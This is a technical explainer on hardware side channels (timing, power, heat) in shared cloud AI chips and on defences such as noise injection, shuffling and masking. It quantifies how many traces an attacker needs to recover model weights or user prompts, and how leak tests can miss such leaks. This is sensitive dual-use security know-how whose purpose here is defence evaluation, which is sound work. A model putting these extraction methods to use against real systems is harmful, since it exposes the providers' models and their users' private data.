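# Noise injection against hardware side channels in cloud AI, and what it costs customers

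## What leaks from shared AI hardware, and what noise is meant to do

Noise injection is a defence against side-channel attacks. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information the system's designers did not mean it to output, such as how long a job takes, how much electricity the chip draws or how warm it gets. Noise injection adds randomness to what an attacker can measure, through extra work, delays, reordering or altered readings. The idea comes from cryptography, where engineers have long had to protect secret keys inside chips. Researchers have considered physical side channels in neural-network chips only in the last decade, according to *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey led from MIT.

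Suppose a company has trained a private language model and serves it to paying users from a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models) that it rents from a cloud provider. An outsider might want the model's architecture, its weights or its users' inputs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) classifies attacks by these same targets. The architecture is the number, type and size of the network's layers. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run a copy without paying for the training. The inputs are whatever users type, which may include medical or financial records.

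These secrets are much larger than a cryptographic key of 128 or 256 bits. A big model has billions of weights, many arithmetic units work on them at once, and an observer usually sees only the combined effect. Lee and colleagues explain that many attacks therefore target coarser information, such as the model's architecture or the category it assigns to an input. This information can still do harm, for example by revealing a patient's diagnosis when the model is a medical classifier.

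### Timing, power and heat

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results in the KV cache, which lets a later request with the same beginning start sooner. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill keeps the arithmetic units fully busy and draws high power for a short time, while decode spends most of its time fetching weights and cached results from memory and draws less power over many steps.

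Timing is the easiest signal to understand, since more work takes longer. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that prefill time rises linearly with the number of input tokens that are not already in the cache. Someone who knows when a request went in and when the first word came back can therefore roughly estimate how much of the prompt was not cached. Lee and colleagues point out that purpose-built neural-network chips generally follow a fixed schedule, whereas ordinary programs often do different work for different data. The timing of these chips therefore tends to show how long a layer took but little about any one weight. A timing difference appears without lag, and how finely an observer can resolve it depends on the observer's clock and on what lies between the observer and the chip.

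Power reveals more detail. Circuits use energy when they switch, so power draw depends on how much of the chip is active and which bits are changing. In a test of the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, *AIMeter* (2025) recorded peak power nearly 90 watts higher during prefill than during decode. Power also depends on the data being processed. In the GPU experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), which multiplied large matrices filled with different patterns of numbers, energy use depended less on the numbers' values than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next.

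The values a chip multiplies can greatly change how much power it draws. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises a measurement on an NVIDIA A100 in which multiplying matrices of random values drew 67% more power on average than multiplying matrices of the same size with fixed values. The random multiplication also ran about 4% slower, with the chip near its design power limit. Another team chose a matrix size that kept the chip from slowing itself down, and saw power change by almost 40% while average run time stayed the same to the microsecond. Data values therefore affect power draw quite generally, and probably affect clock speed mainly when the chip reaches its power limit.

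A GPU's power draw can change with every clock cycle, more than a billion times a second, but *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that the built-in sensor on NVIDIA GPUs refreshes only about ten times a second. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100 the sensor samples only a quarter of the running time. Repetitions of one short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. Although the sensor is crude, a user can read it without administrator rights. A series of such measurements over time, such as the power readings during one request, is called a trace, and most power attacks rely on traces.

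Temperature follows power with a delay. In *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms*, Masti, Rai and colleagues (2015) ran a heavy computation on one core of an eight-core server processor. The core warmed from about 35 °C to 40 °C in 25 milliseconds, then rose slowly to 43 °C. When the work stopped, it fell to 38 °C within another 25 milliseconds and took 11 more seconds to cool completely. Idle neighbouring cores also warmed, the nearer ones more. The sensors could only resolve steps of about 1 °C. A GPU is cooled differently, so its figures will differ, but any chip stores and conducts heat, so some trace of a job outlasts it and spreads beyond the part that did the work.

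### How strangers come to share a GPU

A tenant is a customer who shares a provider's hardware or service with other customers. How much tenants share depends on what they rent.

The company in the example may rent a whole GPU. AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7e instances* describes such machines, which pass the GPU straight through to the customer's virtual machine. Kubernetes, the common software for running jobs on clusters, also gives each job a whole GPU by default. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* calls that inefficient and potentially costly for jobs that need only part of a chip. Sharing is meant to reduce this waste. AWS began selling fractions of a GPU in July 2025, down to one-eighth of a chip with 3 GB of memory, according to *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025).

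Under time slicing, several jobs take turns on one GPU. The vendors disagree about how well this isolates the jobs. Google Cloud lists software-level isolation of address spaces, performance and errors, but without an enforced memory limit. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says the jobs have no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* says they have no memory or compute isolation. A company with a secret model would be safer planning for the lack of isolation that NVIDIA and AWS describe.

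Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA offers on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, is stricter. It divides one GPU into as many as seven instances. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own processors and its own path through the memory system, including separate L2 cache banks and memory controllers. The instances still share some parts. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) names the PCIe link that connects the GPU to the rest of the server, and the last level of the address-translation cache. The GPU also reports power only for the whole chip, though it reports activity for each instance, as Vamja, Ray and colleagues explain in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025).

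Customers of a shared model service send requests to a model that somebody else runs, rather than renting a chip. Many customers' requests pass through the same GPUs and sometimes the same KV cache. The company's users are tenants in this sense, even if the company has the GPU to itself.

### Where the attacker stands

The signals within reach depend mostly on the attacker's position.

| Position | Timing | Power | Temperature |
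|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same chip | Delays in caches, links or turns that both tenants use | The chip's own reading, if the provider exposes it | The chip's own reading, if the provider exposes it |
| Remote user of the same service | Response times, blurred by the network | None directly | None directly |
| Cloud host | Start and end of every job, and much in between | All readings for the chip and the server | All readings for the chip and the server |
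| Someone with physical access | Very fine, from power or electromagnetic traces | A meter on the supply cable or a probe near the chip | External sensors |

Another tenant on the chip can run its own programs, so it can deliberately create contention and time the result. Power is harder for it to interpret, because a reading for the whole chip combines its own work with everyone else's. Vamja and colleagues tried to divide that reading fairly among MIG instances for energy accounting, and found no simple method that worked. Two jobs running together did not always draw the sum of what they drew separately, and better estimates required models fitted to the specific workloads. An attacker has the same difficulty to a lesser degree, since it can recognise a pattern without measuring each job's power accurately.

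A remote user cannot run programs on the machine, which rules out most of these attacks. Drean (2025) makes this argument in *What About Side-Channels?* for the model service of Tinfoil, a company Drean co-founded, and adds that simple rate limits would keep attackers from collecting the thousands of samples they need. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it deals mainly with processor attacks and physical measurements, leaving open what response times alone reveal.

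The host has the broadest access to telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and activity that a chip reports to software. On an ordinary machine it hardly needs them, because it controls the machine and can read a customer's data from memory. Side channels become useful to a host when it can't read the data directly. AWS says it designed its hardware so that nobody, including its own staff, can access customers' workloads. Confidential computing has the same purpose, and uses hardware encryption and access control to keep a customer's data from the provider.

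An attacker with physical access to a GPU is not limited by its slow built-in sensor. Yang and colleagues fitted a meter between the power supply and the GPU and took 5,000 readings a second, about 500 times the sensor's rate. In a data centre, only staff or an intruder could do this to the company's GPU, but attackers can prepare elsewhere. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who buy a device of the same model, record traces of computations they already know, and train a neural network on those traces before attacking the real target.

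### The families of defence

Noise and shuffling make a secret harder to recover from side-channel measurements. Noise lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance in a measurement caused by the secret divided by the variance caused by everything else. A chip can add noise by running dummy work or by switching extra circuits that only draw power irregularly, and a service can add random delays. Shuffling runs independent operations in a random order. A layer of a neural network adds up thousands of products of inputs and weights, and the total is the same in any order apart from rounding, so an attacker who sees a spike in power no longer knows which product caused it. Designers can also randomise which arithmetic unit handles which product, to frustrate a probe that picks out one region of the chip. The secret still affects the measurements under both methods, so an attacker who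 can record the same computation many times can average much of the randomness away.

Masking works on the data. It splits each secret value into random shares that reveal nothing separately. In the arithmetic version the shares add up to the secret under a modulus *K*, meaning that the sum wraps round to zero on reaching *K*:

$$x_1 + x_2 \equiv x \pmod K$$

If a weight is 77 and *K* = 256, the chip might draw a random share of 200 and set the other to 133, because 200 + 133 = 333, which wraps round to 77. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, it multiplies each share separately, getting 88 and 143 after wrapping, and these add up to 231, the right answer. The chip never handles 77 itself. Because it draws a fresh random share each time, power readings for either share alone carry no information about the weight, so an attacker has to combine leakage from both.

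This scheme is awkward to apply to neural networks. They use ordinary arithmetic, which does not wrap round, and the chip cannot carry out many of their steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, on each share separately. Lee and colleagues describe designs that switch to a second kind of sharing for those steps, which splits values bit by bit. Masking also doesn't hide when each layer starts and stops, so it may protect the company's weights but still expose its architecture.

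Constant-time and constant-power operation removes the variation. A service could return every answer after the same interval, whatever the request. In hardware, Mohammadi and colleagues describe balanced logic, circuits in which every operation switches the same number of bits, so that power use looks alike for all data. Perfectly balanced circuits would leave no variation to recover by averaging, but real circuits are only approximately balanced.

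Isolation keeps tenants from observing each other by giving them separate hardware, time or caches. Renting a whole GPU is one form of isolation, and MIG is a partial form. Isolation protects only against attackers who relied on sharing, so the company's remote users can still time its answers, and a technician can still attach a meter. Heat can also get past some forms of isolation. Masti and colleagues observed that heat spreads between programs even when they run on separate cores, and that when programs take turns on one core, heat from the last program remains after the registers and caches are cleared.

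Restricting measurements makes a leak harder to observe without changing the physical effect that causes it. A provider can withhold the power reading from tenants, round it, or refresh it less often, and a service can limit how many requests a user sends. Metal shielding and electrical filters similarly limit what probes can pick up. But honest users also want the power readings, to manage heat and account for energy.

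### Noise added for privacy

AI developers also add noise to protect personal data, which is easy to confuse with adding noise to defend against hardware side channels. In differential privacy, the best-known method, they add measured randomness during training or to a model's outputs, so that the result depends very little on any one person's data. This protects against attacks that work through a model's answers. Mohammadi and colleagues describe membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker tries to rebuild an input, such as a face, from the model's outputs.

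An attacker could attempt membership inference or model inversion even if the chip leaked nothing, so randomizing its power draw doesn't help against these attacks. Private training doesn't stop hardware leaks either, because the model still takes longer to process a longer prompt and its power draw still depends on the bits it processes. Privacy noise can make answers less accurate, whereas noise in timing or power doesn't change the answers but uses extra time and electricity. The company may need both kinds of noise, because stolen weights make membership inference and model inversion easier.

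## How much protection a given amount of noise buys

Because averaging removes noise, we can measure protection by the number of repetitions an attacker needs. Suppose the secret is one yes-or-no fact about the company's model, such as whether a given bit of a weight is 1. When the answer is yes, a particular power reading is higher by *d*. Everything else that affects the reading, including any noise the defender adds, varies independently from one reading to the next with standard deviation *s*.

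The attacker takes *n* readings and averages them. The averages for yes and no still differ by *d*, but the standard deviation of each average shrinks to *s*/√*n*, because independent errors partly cancel. The attacker answers yes if the average lies above the halfway point, which is *d*/2 from either level. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the attacker errs 5% of the time each way when the halfway point is 1.645 standard deviations from each level:

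$$\frac{d}{2} = 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 10.8\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

If the noise is ten times as large as the signal (*s* = 10*d*), a single reading gives the right answer 52% of the time, while about 1,080 readings combined give it 95% of the time. The attacker's advantage (the probability of saying yes when the answer is yes, minus the probability of saying yes when it is no) rises from 0.04 to 0.9. If the defender doubles the noise, the attacker needs about 4,330 readings for the same accuracy.

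A defender who makes noise with dummy circuits needs about four times as many independent circuits to double *s*, because the variances of independent sources add. The number of readings the attacker needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of dummy circuits. Extra noise has little effect if it is smaller than the chip's existing noise. If it is half as large, the attacker needs only a quarter more readings.

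The attacker can also reduce *s* by measuring better. In *Differential Power Analysis in the Presence of Hardware Countermeasures*, Clavier, Coron and Dabbous (2000) used the same square-root law to analyse attacks on smart cards. On an unprotected card running at 3.68 MHz, they needed about 600 traces when they sampled the power 50 million times a second, and about 100 when they sampled it a billion times a second. To cancel that improvement, the card's designer would have had to make the noise about 2.4 times as large.

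### Correlation power analysis

An attacker usually doesn't know in advance what power level goes with each of a weight's many possible values. Correlation power analysis can find the weight without that knowledge. *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (Brier, Clavier and Olivier, 2004) based the method on the observation that a chip's power draw depends on how many bits switch at once. To use it on a neural network, the attacker must know the network's inputs. For each candidate weight, the attacker works out what the chip would have computed for each input and predicts how much power that would have taken. The candidate whose predictions correlate best with the measured power is probably the right one.

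The correlation *ρ* for the right candidate depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If power rises in proportion to the number of switching bits, the formula that Brier and colleagues give amounts to

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}}}$$

With heavy noise, *ρ*² is about equal to the SNR. A correlation calculated from *n* traces is off by about 1/√*n*, so an attacker who wants the right candidate's correlation to be four of these errors above zero needs about 16/*ρ*² traces. That is about 1,600 traces for a correlation of 0.1 and about 160,000 for a correlation of 0.01. Doubling heavy noise halves the correlation and so quadruples the number of traces needed, which is the averaging law again. *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (Mangard, 2004) presents a statistical method of this kind that chip designers can use to compare combinations of defences before building anything.

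Large AI chips produce some noise even when none is injected, because they do many computations at once. Brier and colleagues show that an attacker who can predict only some of the bits that switch together sees a weaker correlation between predictions and measurements. Predicting 4 bits out of 32 reduces the correlation by a factor of √8. By the same formula, if a GPU computes a thousand equally large products at the same moment and the attacker can predict only one, the correlation would fall by a factor of √1,000 and the attacker would need about a thousand times as many traces. This assumes that the other 999 products vary independently.

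### Shuffled operations

Suppose shuffling makes the target multiplication equally likely to run in any of *t* positions. An attacker who watches one position catches it in only one trace out of *t*, so the average shift there falls from *d* to *d*/*t*. Under the averaging law, the attacker then needs *t*² times as many traces.

A better attacker adds up the readings from all *t* positions. The sum always includes the right one, so the full shift *d* comes back. It also includes the noise of *t* readings, which has a standard deviation of *s*√*t* if the noise is independent. The number of traces then grows only by a factor of *t*:

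$$n_{\text{one position}} \approx 10.8\,t^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \qquad n_{\text{summed}} \approx 10.8\,t\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

With *s* = 10*d* and 16 positions, an attacker needs about 277,000 traces if they watch one position and about 17,300 if they sum the positions. A designer who quotes the first figure is assuming that the attacker won't sum them.

Measurements match the first formula. In *Attacking State-of-the-Art Software Countermeasures*, Tillich and Herbst (2008) shuffled 16 operations of the encryption algorithm AES on a smart card. The correlation at any one position fell by a factor of about 16, so an attack would need about 256 times as many traces.

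In simulations from *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues, 2012), an attacker who had studied the device beforehand did better than one who summed. This attacker could calculate, for each position, how probable the reading was under each guess about the key. The gap between the two attackers closed as the noise grew.

They also compared two ways of shuffling the 16 operations. A full random permutation allows 16! orders, about 21 trillion. A simpler version starts at a random operation and continues in the usual sequence, which allows only 16. The calculations above don't distinguish between the two, but real chips also leak hints about the order, and an attacker can easily test 16 orders against those hints. On the 8-bit microcontroller that the team measured, the random-start version was as easy to attack as code with no shuffling. Veyrat-Charvillon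 and colleagues warn that even full permutations only amplify noise the device already has, and a very quiet chip has little.

### Random delays and realignment

Random delays work in a similar way. If a chip inserts dummy instructions at random moments, the operation of interest happens earlier in some traces and later in others, and averaging the traces point by point smears its signal over many clock cycles. Clavier and colleagues calculated how far it spreads. If a dummy cycle follows each real cycle with probability *p*, then after *m* real cycles the operation falls somewhere within a span of about

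$$k \approx 2\sqrt{mp}$$

cycles. In their example *m* is 1,600 and *p* is 12%, so the chip runs about 192 dummy cycles but spreads the operation over only 28. An attacker who ignores the smearing needs 28² = 784 times as many traces. One who sums over a window of 28 cycles needs 28 times as many, which turns 120 traces into 3,360. Because of the square root, a designer who wants to double the spread has to insert four times as many dummy cycles.

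An attacker can undo more of the damage by realigning the traces. If each trace contains a recognisable feature near the secret operation, such as the burst of activity when a layer starts, the attacker can slide the traces until those features line up. If the only delay came before that feature, this removes the delay's effect completely. Delays scattered through the computation are harder to remove, because each one shifts only what comes after it, but an attacker can align a trace piece by piece. Realignment doesn't reduce the noise in the readings themselves.

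A convolutional neural network can learn to work without aligned traces. It applies the same small filter at every position in the trace, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Later layers usually pool neighbouring responses, for instance by keeping the largest, which discards most of the information about exactly when the pattern appeared. The attacker can also train the network on artificially shifted copies of the traces. Summing over a window also reduces the need for alignment, but it includes all the noise in the window, whereas a trained filter first picks out the relevant shape. Training the network requires labelled traces, usually from a device of the same model.

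*Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) shows how much the measured protection depends on the attacker's skill. Chen, Diavastos and colleagues designed a processor that randomly delays instructions whose results aren't needed yet, simulated its power draw while it ran AES, and attacked it in three ways.

| Attacker's method | Traces, unprotected | Traces, random delays | Increase |
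|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate one moment at a time | 1,800 | 470,000 | 261 times |
| Sum over a window first | 1,800 | 22,250 | 12 times |
| Train on a copy of the device first | 400 | 13,500 | 34 times |

The top row alone overstates the processor's security against an attacker who sums by a factor of about 20. The simulation derived power only from data written to the processor's registers, so trace counts for a real chip would differ.

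### Where noise is enough, and where it isn't

The averaging law assumes that the secret stays the same while the attacker collects readings, so noise is most useful for secrets that change quickly. Some encryption schemes replace their keys so often that an attacker gets only one trace per key. *Security Analysis of Deterministic Re-Keying with Masking & Shuffling* (Udvarhelyi, Bronchain and Standaert) examines a scheme of this type and argues that adding masking to it is conceptually useless, because the effort of breaking the combination is only the sum of the efforts of breaking each part.

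A user's prompt is also a short-lived secret, since the company's GPU may process it only once. But the model uses the cached results for the prompt again for every token it generates, so a long answer gives an observer more chances to measure values that depend on the same private text.

A limit on queries helps for the same reason. If *s* = 10*d* and the attacker can take only 100 readings, the attacker guesses right 69% of the time, an advantage of 0.38. Without added noise, the same limit might achieve nothing, because a few readings would be enough. Differential privacy likewise has to budget for repeated queries. The limit has to apply to the secret, not just to each account, because an attacker could otherwise open eleven accounts and take 1,100 readings.

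Noise also matters more when each trace takes longer to record. Tillich and Herbst took about 134 hours to record 500,000 traces, roughly one a second, and 140 seconds to analyse the compressed traces. At that rate, recording 1,080 traces would take 17 minutes and recording 277,000 would take a little over three days. Needing three days might deter a visitor to a data centre, but probably not someone who has the device at home.

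The best case for noise is in combination with masking. Suppose the company's chip splits one secret bit into two random shares, which are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. The attacker has to measure both, subtract the average from each reading and multiply the results. The product is *d*²/4 on average when the shares are equal and −*d*²/4 when they differ, a gap of *d*²/2, while its noise is about *s*². The averaging law then gives

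$$n \approx 10.8\left(\frac{s^2}{d^2/2}\right)^2 \approx 43\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^4$$

At *s* = 10*d* this comes to about 433,000 traces, compared with 1,080 without masking. With masking, doubling the noise multiplies the number by 16 instead of 4. The benefit nearly disappears on a quiet chip, where *s* at half of *d* means masking raises the requirement from about three traces to about eight. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe masking as effective only when there is noise, and treat masking and noise as complementary.

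Brier and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no single defence was absolutely secure, but that two or more together were "practically dissuasive". In 2008 Tillich and Herbst broke a smart card that used both masking and shuffling. Their attack took over a hundred times as much effort as one on an unprotected card. They regard that figure as an upper limit on the protection gained, because someone may find a better attack.

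Noise alone protects model weights poorly. The weights stay the same for as long as the company serves that version of the model, and every copy has the same ones, so an attacker's earlier measurements remain useful when the model moves to another machine. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, a 1,000-token answer uses each weight about 1,000 times. Even if parallel work and added noise made *s* a thousand times *d*, an attacker who knew the values being multiplied and could record each step would need only about 10.8 million uses, or 10,800 such answers. The attacker could then reuse the same recordings to recover each of the other weights. Any fixed amount of independent noise only delays an attacker who can take unlimited measurements.

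### Testing for leaks

A chip maker or cloud provider that adds noise will want to know if it worked. Trying every possible attack is impractical, so laboratories usually begin with a statistical test that looks for any dependence between the data and the measurements. The standard one is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). The tester records one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, or two groups with different fixed inputs. At each moment in the trace, the tester then compares the groups' averages with Welch's *t*-test:

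$$t = \frac{\bar X - \bar Y}{\sqrt{S_x^2/n + S_y^2/n}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two averages, *S*² is the variance within a group and *n* is the number of traces in each group. A *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Chance alone would produce a value that extreme about seven times in a million.

The averaging law applies to the tester as well. If the groups' true averages differ by *d*, the expected value of *t* with *n* traces in each group is (*d*/*s*)√(*n*/2), so at *s* = 10*d* the tester needs about 4,050 traces per group to reach 4.5. A laboratory that stopped at 1,000 per group would expect a *t* of about 2.2 and probably pass the chip, yet an attacker who already knew the two power levels could read the secret with 1,080 traces.

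TVLA can also miss a leak because it looks only at averages. Perfect masking, for example, leaves the average of a reading unchanged but can still alter its spread. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose replacing the *t*-test with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions. The tester pools the 2*n* readings taken at one moment and sorts them from lowest to highest. Among the lowest *i* readings, *M<sub>i</sub>* come from the first group. If the data make no difference, *M<sub>i</sub>* should be close to half of *i* all the way up the list. The test squares the departures from half, weights them and adds them up:

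$$A^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2n-1}\frac{4\,\left(M_i - \tfrac{i}{2}\right)^2}{i\,(2n-i)}$$

The denominator is small at both ends of the list, so unusually low and high readings get extra weight. The team calculated that a threshold of 11.18 gives the same false-alarm rate as a threshold of 4.5 in TVLA.

They tried both tests on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, running on a microcontroller that shuffled the 784 multiplications of one neuron. From about 20,000 traces per group, the new test consistently indicated a leak, while TVLA mostly stayed near its threshold. In one setting, TVLA detected no leak, and the new test exceeded its threshold at three of 108,300 moments. Those three crossings alone are modest evidence, because chance would produce 0.7 false alarms on average if the moments were independent.

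The follow-up attack is more persuasive. Mikulec and colleagues took the two most prominent moments from each test and ran a correlation attack with 50,000 traces. The moments from the new test led to the correct exponent of the target weight, which gives its size to within a factor of two, but the moments from TVLA did not. The attack targeted a single weight, assumed it lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and tried values in steps of 0.0001, which left only 14 possible exponents. The experiment shows that shuffling left exploitable leakage on a small chip, but recovering one exponent is far from copying a model.

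Even with a newer test, a pass means only that the test detected no leak in the number of traces used, not that no leak exists. Chen and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a chip which passes TVLA with a certain number of traces is safe against attacks that use the same number. They advise against using the *t*-test for defences that only hide a signal, because these leave a difference in the averages that a larger sample can reveal. Random delays cause a further problem because both tests compare readings taken at the same moment, while a delayed leak is spread over many moments. Mikulec and colleagues mention a test that trains a neural network to tell the two groups apart. It can handle misaligned traces but needs extra data and training.

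A tester can show conclusively that a design is insecure, but evidence of security is "more open-ended", according to Kocher's *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*. That evidence also depends on what the tester knows about the design. Bronchain and Standaert's *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations* (2020) used a published AES program from France's cybersecurity agency to examine the limits of evaluations that keep the design secret. A company that rents a GPU has the same difficulty, because it can't inspect the chip's circuits and may not know which defences they include. If a vendor quotes a number of traces, the company should ask what attack produced it, and whether the attacker first summed or realigned the traces or trained on a copy of the chip.

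## Shuffling the order of computation

In a fully connected layer of a neural network, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight of its own. It then adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$y_i = \phi\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other's results, so the chip can compute them in any order, as it can the products within each neuron. But the layers must run in sequence, because each takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Shuffling therefore happens within a layer, and an observer can still see where each layer starts and stops.

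### Four neurons in a random order

Software usually draws the order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm. It starts from a list and works backwards from the last position. At each position it draws a random number, divides it by the number of items not yet settled, and uses the remainder to choose which item to swap in. For four neurons A, B, C and D in positions 0 to 3, one run might go like this:

| Random number | Divided by | Remainder | Positions swapped | List afterwards |
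|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 and 1 | A D C B |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 and 0 | C D A B |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 | D C A B |

The chip computes D first, then C, A and B. The three steps have four, three and two possible outcomes, so the algorithm can produce all 24 orders, each with practically equal probability.

The results return to their places because the chip uses each label both to fetch the neuron's weights and to choose where to store its output. If the correct outputs for A to D are 5, 8, 6 and 1, the chip computes the 1 first but stores it in D's slot. The next layer reads 5, 8, 6, 1, as it would have without shuffling. The products inside a neuron work similarly. In *BLACKJACK*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues give code for a shuffled layer in which one shuffled index selects both an input and its weight.

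An attacker who watches the first position now observes neuron A in only a quarter of the runs. By the averaging law, the attacker needs 16 times as many traces, or 4 times as many if they sum all four positions.

### A leak in the shuffler

An attacker who learns the order can undo the shuffling, and the division step can reveal it. Very simple processors, such as the ARM M0+, have no circuit for division. They divide in software by repeated shifting and subtracting, and the time and power this takes depend on the numbers.

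Ganesan and colleagues used this to break software shuffling. The attacker already knows the divisors, because they count down from the number of items (4, 3, 2 in the example). To find the random numbers, the team trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple tests, on recordings of known divisions. The trees identified the number correctly every time from a single trace, because a division lasts many clock cycles and provides many measurements. An attacker who knows the random numbers (9, 6 and 4 in the example) can repeat the three swaps and put each piece of the trace back in its usual place, which removes the protection that shuffling gave.

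Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, repaired the algorithm by masking the division. Suppose *m* items remain and the random number is *r*. The chip holds a secret pair of numbers *a* and *b* whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *m*. It also draws a second random number *q*, and computes

$$u = (r\,a + q\,m) \bmod m \qquad\qquad j = u\,b \bmod m$$

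Multiplying by *b* cancels the earlier multiplication by *a*, so *j* is the same remainder the original algorithm would have used. In the first step of the example, *m* is 4 and *r* is 9. With *a* = *b* = 3 and *q* = 5, the chip divides 47 by 4 and gets the remainder *u* = 3. It then multiplies 3 by 3 to get 9, which leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 4, as before. An attacker who reads the division of 47 learns 47 and 3, but not the remainder 1 that the algorithm uses.

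The second formula would normally need another division. The team avoids it with Blakely's method, which multiplies one binary digit at a time. For each digit, the chip doubles a running total, adds *b* if the digit is 1, and subtracts *m* up to twice if the total is too large.

The mask has a small gap, because *u* is zero exactly when *j* is zero, for every secret pair. In the example, an attacker would learn the second swap. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, this would reveal about six swaps per run, far too few to restore the order. Blakely's method also subtracts only when necessary, which could also leak information. Puškáč and colleagues argue that the new shuffler resists the division attack, but in their experiment they attacked the network's multiplications, not the shuffler.

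In that experiment, a small network ran on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. Without protection, a few hundred traces were enough to recover a weight. With the repaired shuffling, the attack found only whether the weight was positive or negative, even with 50,000 traces. The number of neurons in each layer also remained visible. However, the 50,000 figure comes from one attack on one very small network. Mikulec and colleagues, working with two members of the team, later recovered a weight's exponent from the same number of traces of a shuffled network by choosing better moments to measure.

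The repair adds little time because the masked shuffler, though much slower than the plain one, runs only once per layer. Compared with ordinary software shuffling, the whole computation took 4% longer with 100 neurons per layer and 0.49% longer with 1,000. The percentage falls because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons needs about a thousand swaps but a million multiplications. Compared with no protection, the computation took between 4% and 10% longer. The chip also has to store the secret pairs, in two lists about as long as the largest layer.

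### Shuffling in hardware

BlackJack, the design by Ganesan and colleagues, avoids division by adding a small shuffling circuit to the processor. The circuit splits the operations into bins and keeps a counter for each. It picks a bin at random, outputs that bin's counter as the next operation, and adds one to the counter. When a bin runs out, the circuit picks a nearby one with operations left. Because the number of bins is a power of two, the circuit can select a bin directly from a few random bits, without calculating a remainder.

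*Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware* (Ganesan, 2024) presents the same design with the same overheads under the name FARO. The name comes from the faro shuffle, which interleaves packets of cards without changing the order inside each packet, as the design does with its bins. If A and B are in one bin and C and D are in the other, A always comes before B and C before D, so only 6 of the 24 orders are possible.

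On a system built around an ARM M0+ processor, BlackJack added 2.46% to chip area, 3.28% to power and an average of 0.56% to running time across seven models. Shuffling the same models in software added 101% to running time on average and 271% in the worst case. Puškáč and colleagues measured only 4% to 10%, probably in large part because their method draws one order for the whole layer rather than a new one for every neuron. However, an attacker who works out that order has it for every neuron in the layer.

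Ganesan and colleagues claim that BlackJack makes an attack take centuries. For a neuron with 64 weights and 16 bins, they calculate more than 10<sup>56</sup> years at 1,000 traces a second. They assume that the attacker has to try every possible order, but an attacker who averages traces doesn't need to know the order. The first operation always comes from the front of one of the 16 bins, so the neuron's first weight is in first place once in 16 runs on average. The attacker then needs 256 times as many traces under the averaging law. The attack on the unprotected device needed about 100 traces, which suggests about 25,600 for this weight, or 26 seconds of recording. This is a rough estimate, and BlackJack also shuffles the neurons, so the attacker would have to work out which neuron each recovered weight belongs to, but the attack would still probably take much closer to hours than to centuries.

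The team's test used too few traces to show whether shuffling stops the attack. The attack needed 30 traces without shuffling, and it still failed with 1,000 after the team shuffled 16 weights. But an attacker watching one position should expect to need about 7,700 traces (30 × 16²).

### Reordering a processor's instructions

BlackJack requires programmers to mark the loops they want shuffled. *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) describes a processor that reorders any program's instructions without changing its code. The processor loads the next few instructions into a buffer, checks which are ready to run, picks one of those at random and refills its slot.

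An instruction is ready if it doesn't need a result that another instruction in the buffer hasn't produced yet. Some instructions only appear to depend on each other because programs reuse a small set of registers, the processor's storage slots for values in use. ShuffleV has spare registers, so it can remove these conflicts by giving each new result its own slot. Branches are harder to handle because the processor can't determine which instructions come next until it has evaluated the branch. It can wait, which slows the program, or predict the next instructions and discard the work if the prediction is wrong.

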